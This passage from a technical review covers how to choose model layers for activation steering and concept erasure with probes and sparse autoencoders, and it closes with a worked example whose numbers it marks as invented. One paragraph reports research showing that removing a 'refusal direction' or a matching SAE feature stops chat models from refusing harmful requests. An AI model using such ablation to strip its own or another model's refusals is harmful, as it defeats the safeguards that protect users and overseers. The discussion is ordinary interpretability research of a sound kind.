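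Capacity is how much a change along $v$ alters the output. Alignment is whether that alteration favours the concept's tokens over others. Responsiveness depends only on the prompt. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $P$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when $P$ is one half and about 0.01 when $P$ is one in ten thousand. The same vector, with the same capacity and alignment, would have about fifty times less effect at the lower probability.

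A probe's accuracy does not measure any of these quantities. Shafran and Geva measured them for 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in a small part of activation space, equivalent to 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

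They then restricted probes to the 128 directions with the most capacity. Accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but steering scores rose by between 17 per cent in Llama and 118 per cent in Gemma. So two probes at the same layer can detect a concept almost equally well but differ greatly in how well they steer. An edit may therefore fail because the engineer chose the wrong direction at a suitable layer. The usual steering vector, the difference between averages, had 26 per cent more capacity than the ordinary probe's direction and often steered about as well as the restricted probes.

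Even a good direction works only for some inputs. For different prompts, Shafran and Geva separately computed the direction that would best promote a concept. In most of the models, the cosine similarity between these directions stayed below 0.2. Scoring a layer by averaging over prompts can therefore hide prompts on which the edit does nothing.

An edit's influence can also disappear between the chosen layer and the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a language model at layer 9, where probes for all the topics studied were close to their best. The change was present at that layer but disappeared within a few more, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. The paper attributes this to later layers compensating for the change. Steering a range of layers produced an effect that persisted to the output, so in a case like this no criterion for choosing a single layer would have worked.

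*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap for individual cases. In medical language models, linear probes could detect a type of failure, but steering did not reliably correct it. Across cases, the probe's confidence had a correlation of −0.002 with the effect of steering.

Separability can also lead someone to overlook a layer that matters. In Huang and Chang's counting network, choosing by probe accuracy would have meant passing over the middle-layer patches that controlled the answer.

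### When discriminability does worse than chance

Billa's comparison covers layers where steering fails to help, but Nguyen and colleagues found that steering a layer chosen by separability can also make the output worse. In Qwen-3B, steering one layer chosen by discriminability alone did worse than steering a random layer or not steering at all, although the same criterion helped in Llama-3B. When they steered one, two or three layers at once in five models, choosing layers by discriminability beat choosing them at random in only 5 of the 15 settings. In Qwen-3B, the average probability of the intended answer fell from 61.1 per cent with one steered layer to 56.4 per cent with three.

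They suggest, plausibly, that variation shared by the two prompts in a pair, such as topic and format, cancels out in the steering vector but still lowers discriminability.

Their own score, TopoSteer, is the length $\mathcal L$ of the shortest network connecting the differences within pairs. To compare it with discriminability, they fix the averages of the two groups and multiply the individual variation by $\sigma$. The difference for pair $i$ is then $\delta_i=\mu+\sigma\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the average difference and $\xi_i$ is the pair's deviation from it. If $B$ measures the scatter between groups along the steering vector and $W$ the scatter within them, the two scores are

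$$D(\sigma)=\frac{B}{B+\sigma^2W},\qquad \mathcal L(\sigma)=\sigma\,\mathcal L(1).$$

Moving all the points by $\mu$ doesn't change the network's length, but stretching the deviations multiplies its length by the same factor. If $B=W$, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 lowers discriminability from 0.5 to 0.2 and doubles TopoSteer's score.

The theorem proves that the scores can rank layers in opposite orders, but not that TopoSteer's order is better. The more the pairs vary, the less well their average describes any of them, so we might expect a high score to mean worse steering. The evidence for TopoSteer is its results, which are mixed. This table gives the average probability of the intended answer, in per cent, when Nguyen's team steered more than one layer.

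| Model | Two layers: LayerNavigator | Two: TopoSteer | Two: TopoSteer, directions only | Three layers: LayerNavigator | Three: TopoSteer | Three: TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama-8B | 84.9 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.2 | 60.9 | 77.6 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 79.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 86.1 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 85.4 |
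| Qwen-32B | 83.1 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

Including the single-layer results, standard TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator (the score that adds consistency to discriminability) in seven of fifteen settings, lost in seven and tied in one. Nguyen and colleagues report ten wins, but they count the better of TopoSteer's two versions in each setting.

The largest gains, all in Qwen-3B, come from the version that scales every difference to a length of one. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for TopoSteer, which is that the lengths matter. In one Qwen-3B task, this version chose the last three layers and reached an average probability of 84.9 per cent, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6 per cent. The advantage may simply come from acting close to the output, which would fit Billa's results.

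TopoSteer also tends to penalise separation, because Nguyen's team divide each number in the activations by its standard deviation over both groups before measuring the network. Moving the groups apart increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the network. A score that tends to penalise separation did about as well as one that rewards it, which suggests that separation had little to do with how well steering worked in these tasks.

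W2S-Multi tests the layers directly, using trials on labelled examples to learn which ones to steer for each prompt. It averaged 81.3 per cent against TopoSteer's 78.9 and did better in four of the five models, but took about twice as long to run.

### Locating a fact doesn't identify the best layer to edit

Tests that intervene on the network can mislead too, not just probes and other passive measures. Hase and colleagues used one such test, causal tracing, to locate facts, but once the edited layer was known, the tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The correlation was near zero at most other layers.

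One objection to the main experiment is that the editing method, ROME, scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The variation that the choice of layer did explain probably came mostly from the difference between the last layer and the others.

However, Hase's team repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five editing tasks. The choice of layer now explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing accounted for at most 3.2 percentage points more. One of the tasks was to make the model less likely to give the correct answer, which is close to concept erasure, and tracing was no more useful there. Tracing helped most on the task designed to resemble it, in which the team corrupted the subject of the prompt and edited the model to give the correct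 answer anyway.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, not where an edit can override it. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit at layer 6 might outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute. Wang and Veitch's later finding that well-optimised edits can succeed at random locations supports this conclusion.

Shafran and Geva's three factors partly resolve the puzzle this left by explaining why adding the same vector can have a large effect in one place and a small effect in another. But Shafran and Geva tested only changes to activations, while Hase's team changed the model's weights, so the factors may not predict the best layer for a weight edit.

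### Disentangled features can have entangled effects

The edits discussed so far do too little, but an edit based on a well-separated feature can also do too much. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 simple sentences with controlled voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained SAEs on middle-layer activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

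By the usual measures, the concepts were well separated. Linear probes for each concept were accurate on that concept and no better than chance on the others. Most SAE features also predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least ten features.

Mueller's team then steered each concept with its most influential feature. They scored selectivity as the change in the target's log-probability divided by the total change for all unrelated concepts:

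$$S=\frac{|\Delta\log p(\text{target})|}{\sum_{\text{unrelated}}|\Delta\log p(\text{other})|}.$$

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 across SAEs. At 0.25, the changes in unrelated values add up to four times the change in the target. That sum covers seven to nine values, such as "past tense" and "negative sentiment", so a typical one would change about half as much as the target. Some features were much more selective, with scores as high as 2.74.

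When the team steered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.93 or more), so interference between features didn't cause these side effects. Each feature seems to change its own part of the activation, but the later layers turn that change into changes in several concepts.

The experiment is limited evidence about layers. It used artificial sentences, and because it used SAEs at only one layer, we don't know whether another layer would have given cleaner results. The interventions were also strong, setting a feature to five times its highest normal value, and they changed only one of the many features that carried each concept. Still, this layer would have met any criterion based on the separation of activations or features, and the edits there were not selective.

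### Concepts that stay close together at every layer

Changing the layer may not help much for some concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that a concept can't be cleanly erased from an image generator if the concept's activations overlap with those of related concepts.

They measure overlap with a coefficient $\kappa$, the share of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. They estimate it by taking activations from 50 prompts for the target and counting how many lie close to an activation for a related concept. "Close" means no further apart than two typical activations for the target. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\kappa$ was 0.89 for dogs, whose neighbours include puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles, whose neighbours include palaces and fortresses.

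The ranking of five concepts was similar at all six layers tested, with rank correlations of at least 0.80, so a concept that was badly entangled at one layer tended to be badly entangled at the others. The values of $\kappa$ were less stable. For castles, $\kappa$ was 0.77 at an earlier step in generating the image.

The argument for a limit on erasure goes as follows:

1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target after erasure. A prompt that used to produce it reliably must drop from a probability of about 1 to at most $\varepsilon$.
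2. Assume that the probability can change by at most $L$ for each unit the activation moves. The activation must then move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
3. Assume this minimum applies throughout the target's region. A share $\kappa$ of the region also belongs to other concepts, so their activations move too. If $\gamma$ is the allowed average movement for other concepts, then

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

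With the same $\varepsilon$ and $L$, the minimum is 3.3 times larger for dogs than for castles. Erasing dogs with STEREO, one of the most aggressive erasure methods, moved activations for neighbouring concepts by 257.0 on average, while erasing castles moved them by 75.9, a measured ratio of 3.4.

The third step is the weakest. An overlap that covers some share of the target's region doesn't necessarily contain the same share of the prompts for other concepts, so Wang and colleagues need a further regularity assumption. If other concepts cover a much larger region, most of their prompts could fall outside the overlap and stay where they are.

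A probe can still separate concepts that overlap in this sense. Suppose the target's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, and a neighbour's between 1.1 and 2. Two typical target activations are about 0.3 apart, so the estimate of $\kappa$ is about 0.2, yet a boundary at 1.05 separates the concepts perfectly. In principle, a precise enough edit could move only the activations below the boundary. The impossibility seems to hold only for edits that treat nearby activations alike.

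Existing methods do appear to behave that way. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen of them on five concepts, and none averaged both more than 90 per cent on erasure and more than 80 per cent on preserving neighbours. The model still produced 32 per cent of the neighbouring concepts correctly after STEREO erased castles, but only 1.8 per cent after it erased dogs. The trend was much weaker with five additional concepts and four methods, where average preservation fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent as $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

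The text encoder might separate concepts better than the image generator's own layers. Nine of ten concepts overlapped in the CLIP text encoder of the image model SDXL, but Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap for five concepts in the T5 encoder of another image model, FLUX. This is mildly encouraging for CLEAR, which also works on a T5-based encoder. But the comparison involves few concepts, and the team didn't test whether erasing in the T5 encoder did less damage.

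### Does separability at least limit the damage?

A defender of separability could concede that edits at a separable layer may have no effect, but argue that separability still limits collateral damage. An engineer would use it to rule out layers where an edit would remove too much, then use another method to find which of the remaining layers influence the output.

Some of the evidence fits this reply, because edits did more harm when the target shared more with other content. STEREO damaged neighbouring concepts most when they overlapped most with the target. In the medical models, about 88 per cent of the signal that distinguished failures was shared with the computation the models needed for the task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports that erasing the concept reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' contrastive training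 made it easier to erase one combination of object and style from an image generator while keeping similar ones.

But these studies compare concepts or SAEs, while the reply depends on separability predicting damage across layers. The closest evidence is CLEAR's results for nudity, which give the reply little support. The probe's error rate was almost the same at blocks 16 and 18, yet the videos followed their prompts far less closely after erasure at block 16. Erasure there also removed much more of the nudity, so the extra damage may reflect a stronger edit.

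Mueller and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with the reply, because the concepts were separable at the layer where the team intervened and the side effects were still large. Separation in the activations limits how much other content an edit directly removes at that layer, but not how the change affects later layers. To limit damage, an engineer would therefore need to measure changes in other concepts at the output, as Mueller's team did, and compare layers at equal erasure strength.

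## What is reconstruction quality still good for, and how can the criteria be combined?

Reconstruction quality is a useful test of whether an SAE works well enough at a layer to use there, though it is a poor way to rank layers. The test matters most for methods that put the rebuilt activation back into the network, because whatever the SAE failed to rebuild is missing from every later layer. An engineer can use reconstruction to rule out layers, separability to narrow down the rest, and trial edits to choose among those that remain.

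### Replacing an activation or subtracting from it

An engineer can remove a concept with an SAE by replacement or by subtraction. Let $S$ be the set of features for the target, and let $v=\sum_{q\in S} f_q d_q$ be their contribution to the reconstruction, where $f_q$ is a feature's activation strength and $d_q$ its direction. Replacement sets these features to zero and gives the next layer the SAE's output instead of the original activation. Subtraction keeps the original activation and takes away $v$:

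$$h'_{replace} = \hat h - v = h - v + (\hat h - h), \qquad h'_{subtract} = h - v .$$

Replacement therefore adds the whole reconstruction error, $\hat h - h$, to every activation, including those from prompts that never mention the target. When Zehavi and colleagues tried it, their models got worse on retained authors and Wikipedia text even before they removed any features. They switched to subtraction, which CLEAR also uses.

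Subtraction still depends on part of the reconstruction. Suppose the selected features rebuild the target's component and nothing else. A perfect edit would leave every other component intact. Under the assumptions behind the energy formula, the average squared distance from that perfect edit is

$$\text{replacement: } \sum_{j\neq t} E_j(1-C_j), \qquad \text{subtraction: } E_t(1-C_t),$$

where $t$ is the target. The two add up to the total reconstruction error. If that total is 10, and the SAE captures 80 per cent of a target with an energy of 0.5, subtraction leaves 0.1 of the target behind, while replacement loses 9.9 of everything else. A mediocre FVU is thus much less of a problem for subtraction, as long as the SAE captures the target well. (Real features also carry other content, which both methods remove.)

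Reconstruction also makes the features' directions meaningful. SCALPEL's contrastive loss doesn't depend on those directions, so an SAE trained on this loss alone could learn very selective features with arbitrary directions. Subtracting those directions would damage the activation without removing the target.

An engineer who subtracts a direction computed from the average activations doesn't need an SAE, and can ignore reconstruction altogether.

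### How much harm does a given error do?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than replacing them with random points equally far from the original activations. This suggested that SAEs make errors in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison, because random noise spreads equally over all directions, including many along which real activations hardly vary. So they also tried noise with the same covariance as real activations, and differences between pairs of real activations. These changes had effects much closer to those of the SAE's errors. At layer 6 the effects were nearly the same, though the match varied considerably between layers.

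So SAE errors seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also supports this. GPT-2 responded almost identically whether the experimenters pushed one activation towards a second real activation or towards the second activation's SAE reconstruction. It responded slightly later to the reconstruction, which suggests that the SAE had lost some information.

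However, the errors are partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high errors on the same contexts as smaller ones. An SAE can therefore have a low average FVU and still consistently reconstruct a group of prompts badly.

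The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. For a small error, the change in the model's loss is roughly

$$L(\hat h) - L(h) \approx g^\top(\hat h - h),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. An error at right angles to $g$ does almost nothing, while an equally large error along $g$ does the most harm. FVU treats the two alike.

In an extreme example from the 2026 research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, an SAE with eight active features explained 96 per cent of the variance at a middle layer of Pythia-410M, but replacing the activations with its reconstructions raised the model's loss by 76 per cent. Part of the problem was too little training. In the smaller Pythia-70M, training an SAE on five times as much text raised explained variance only from 81 to 86 per cent, but halved the increase in loss from 66 to 33 per cent.

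Large errors can also be fairly harmless. Lee and Heimersheim point out that end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, generally have high reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that had a higher normalised error than a TopK SAE (0.24 compared with 0.13) but made the model better at predicting the next token. The paper attributes this to the SAE dropping directions that are irrelevant to the prediction. Such an SAE may not suit concept erasure, because it also moved the model's output further from the original, and erasure is meant to leave everything except the concept unchanged.

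### When separation and reconstruction improve together

The two criteria do not always compete. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs at one late layer in each of three models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They took the SAE codes for months, weekdays and chemical elements and clustered the codes for each concept. They then shifted the clusters to lower a loss that combined reconstruction error with a penalty for changing the clusters' overall arrangement.

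Larger shifts generally moved the clusters further apart and lowered the error. For months in Pythia, the largest shift gave an average distance between cluster centres of 13.7 and a squared error of 248, compared with 8.2 and 471 for the smallest. The correlation between distance and error was −0.89, −0.97 and −0.93 in the three models. Sun and colleagues conclude that greater separability causes better reconstruction.

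The experiment doesn't establish this, because the procedure minimises the reconstruction error directly. A larger step would lower the error and move the clusters further even if distance had no effect. The team also tried replacing the arrangement penalty with a term that rewards distance. That term contributed almost nothing to the loss, yet the clusters still moved apart. They take this as support for their conclusion, but it fits the opposite conclusion at least as well, that reducing the error pushed the clusters apart. A better test would separate the clusters without using the error and then measure how the error changed. Weekdays in Gemma were also an exception, since the largest step increased both the distance and the error.

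Even if the causal claim is right, it concerns clusters within one concept at one layer, such as January and June within months. Separating those clusters is a different task from separating months from everything else.

The result is still plausible where differences between groups make up much of the variance. An SAE that rebuilt two distant clusters as one would make a large error, so reconstruction training favours keeping them apart. The energy formula implies that an SAE cannot lose a concept entirely if the concept's share of the variance is larger than the FVU. Sun's team probably met this condition, because they used only prompts about the concept and discarded the activations for irrelevant words such as prepositions. The condition is less likely to hold for ordinary prompts, where unrelated content such as deserts and backlighting also adds variance.

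The aims are also compatible when an SAE could learn any of several equally accurate reconstructions. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proved that two reconstructions with the same error and sparsity can preserve different information for linear probes. Deshpande then added a term to SAE training that penalises mismatch between the predictions of probes fitted to the original activations and those of probes fitted to the reconstructions. In three pairs of runs on GPT-2 Small, this reduced the mismatch by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent, and reconstruction error fell very slightly. SAEParate, by contrast, improved separation but increased reconstruction error by about a quarter.

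A simplified linear version of the problem shows where the room for improvement comes from. If a direction has variance $s$, measured relative to the probe's penalty on large weights, leaving it out adds an amount proportional to $s$ to the reconstruction error but only $\big(s/(s+1)\big)^2$ to the mismatch. Leaving out a direction with $s=100$ therefore adds 100 times as much reconstruction error as leaving out one with $s=1$, but only about 4 times as much mismatch (0.98 compared with 0.25). Keeping the stronger direction is better by both measures, but an engineer who cares about a task that uses the weaker one can reverse the mismatch ranking by weighting that task about four times as heavily. In an experiment on artificial data, Deshpande gave extra weight to a chosen set of weak features, and their mismatch fell by 25 per cent with no visible loss in reconstruction quality.

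These gains apply to probes refitted to the reconstruction, but the network's later layers stay fixed. A reconstruction could preserve every refitted probe's predictions and still be rotated in a way that later layers couldn't use, which is why Deshpande keeps reconstruction error in the loss. The new SAEs also did worse on a test of whether GPT-2 can identify who received an object in a sentence. In Pythia, one comparison found no improvement in probes limited to a few features, so better probe results don't guarantee a cleaner feature to subtract.

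### A concept that the SAE's training data rarely contained

How well an SAE represents a particular concept depends heavily on its training data. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using web text for one and chatbot conversations for the other. They tested how well each represented the "refusal direction", the average difference between activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests. Earlier work had found that removing this direction stops chat models from refusing.

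On conversations, the web-text SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance and the chat SAE 81 per cent. The gap was much larger for refusal, where more than 32 features from the web-text SAE were needed to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. Removing the chat SAE feature closest to the refusal direction bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the direction itself. The closest web-text feature worked less well and seemed to respond to any mention of harm.

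Both SAEs used the same layer, and removing the refusal direction worked, so the problem was the web-text SAE. Kissane's team suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the SAE to learn a feature for them. An engineer who compared layers using web-text SAEs could have rejected a good layer. The team studied only one small model and trained one SAE on each dataset, so the gap may differ in other settings.

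They also used a measure that helps with layer selection. Let $r$ be the difference between the average positive and negative activations, and $\hat r$ the same difference after reconstruction. The relative error for the target is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

$\rho$ is 0 if the SAE preserves the difference perfectly and 1 if it loses the difference completely. Unlike FVU, $\rho$ can differ between parachutes and nudity at the same layer. But it can't replace separability, because in layer A of the two-layer example $\rho$ is 0 even though the target is barely detectable.

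### A procedure for choosing a layer

CLEAR adds its reconstruction error to its contrastive loss, so a layer with a very low error can make up for poor separation. Using reconstruction as a floor avoids this, because a layer gets no extra credit for exceeding the minimum. An engineer could proceed as follows:

1. *Set a floor for reconstruction.* Measure $\rho$ and FVU on the kind of prompts that the edited model will receive, and exclude any dominant direction from the FVU. Delisle and Tan show that if the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, and the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the FVU for the rest is about $\mathrm{FVU}/(1-w)$. For methods that use replacement, also check how much the output changes when no feature is removed. The right threshold depends on how much damage is acceptable.
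2. *Score separability on held-out examples with close negatives.* Easy negatives can make every layer look almost perfect. Some examples should come from a new source, because SAE features may not transfer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports inconsistent transfer between domains for features that detect whether a question is answerable.
3. *Shortlist a few layers at different depths.* Testing three neighbouring layers reveals little more than testing one. Since the most separable layer may have little influence on the output, include a lower-scoring layer as a control. If the control does as well as the others, separability is a poor guide for this concept and the search should be wider.
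4. *Edit at each layer and compare the results at equal damage.* The same strength $\gamma$ can be a mild edit at one layer and a severe one at another. Measure damage on prompts without the target, where the edit should change nothing.
5. *Report the whole trade-off curve.* Two layers' curves can cross, so a single point on each could favour either. Zehavi and colleagues traced such curves by varying the strength of each edit. Make the final comparison on fresh prompts, to avoid rewarding a lucky result.

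A layer that fails the first step may only need a better SAE. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training their SAEs and added it back to the reconstructions afterwards. Replacing the model's activations with these reconstructions did up to 44 per cent less damage to the model.

The trial edits are the most demanding step, but scores calculated beforehand are weak substitutes for them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how interpretable their features were with how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better only about 65 per cent of the time. When the team selected the most effective features for steering, the correlation disappeared.

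Delisle and Tan found that the choice of features matters too. They tried to switch Pythia-1.4B's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions. This never worked until they excluded features that partly encoded the dominant direction, and then it worked 32 per cent of the time.

### An invented example with four layers

Suppose an engineer wants to remove the concept of parachutes from a text-to-video model and has an SAE for each of four layers of the model's text encoder. The numbers here are invented. To meet the floor, a layer must have an FVU below 25 per cent outside the dominant direction and a $\rho$ below 0.5.

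| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | 1.2% | 9% | 14% | 38% |
| Variance in the dominant direction | 90% | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| FVU outside that direction | 12% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| Relative error for the target, $\rho$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| AUC against kitchens | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AUC against kites and hang-gliders | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

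Layer 5 has the best FVU, even after the correction for the dominant direction. Layer 15 has the best separability, but the difference is worth acting on only when measured with the close negatives. Layer 20 falls below the floor for reconstruction quality, so the engineer sets it aside unless a better SAE becomes available. Layers 10 and 15 remain on the shortlist, with layer 5 as the control.

The engineer then edits at each of these three layers with a range of strengths. Damage is the percentage of kite and hang-glider prompts that the model handled correctly before the edit and gets wrong afterwards. The table gives the percentage of parachute prompts that still produce a parachute at each level of damage.

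| | 2% damage | 5% damage | 10% damage | 20% damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 81% | 72% | 60% | 44% |
| Layer 10 | 48% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| Layer 15 | 55% | 40% | 21% | 5% |

If the engineer can accept 5 per cent damage, layer 10 is the best choice, although neither FVU nor separability ranked it first. The control did much worse than both shortlisted layers, so separability was still useful for ruling out layer 5.

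Comparing the layers at equal edit strength would have wrongly favoured layer 15. Suppose that an edit with $\gamma = 1$ leaves 31 per cent of parachutes at layer 10 and 15 per cent at layer 15, but causes 4 per cent damage at layer 10 and 14 per cent at layer 15. A stronger edit at layer 10 that also caused 14 per cent damage would leave only about 11 per cent of parachutes.

The curves cross between 10 and 20 per cent damage, so layer 15 might be better for someone who needs nearly every parachute gone. With 200 independent videos for each result, the 18-point gap at 5 per cent damage is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4-point gap at 20 per cent damage is about 1.6 standard errors, so the engineer would need more videos from both layers before choosing layer 15.
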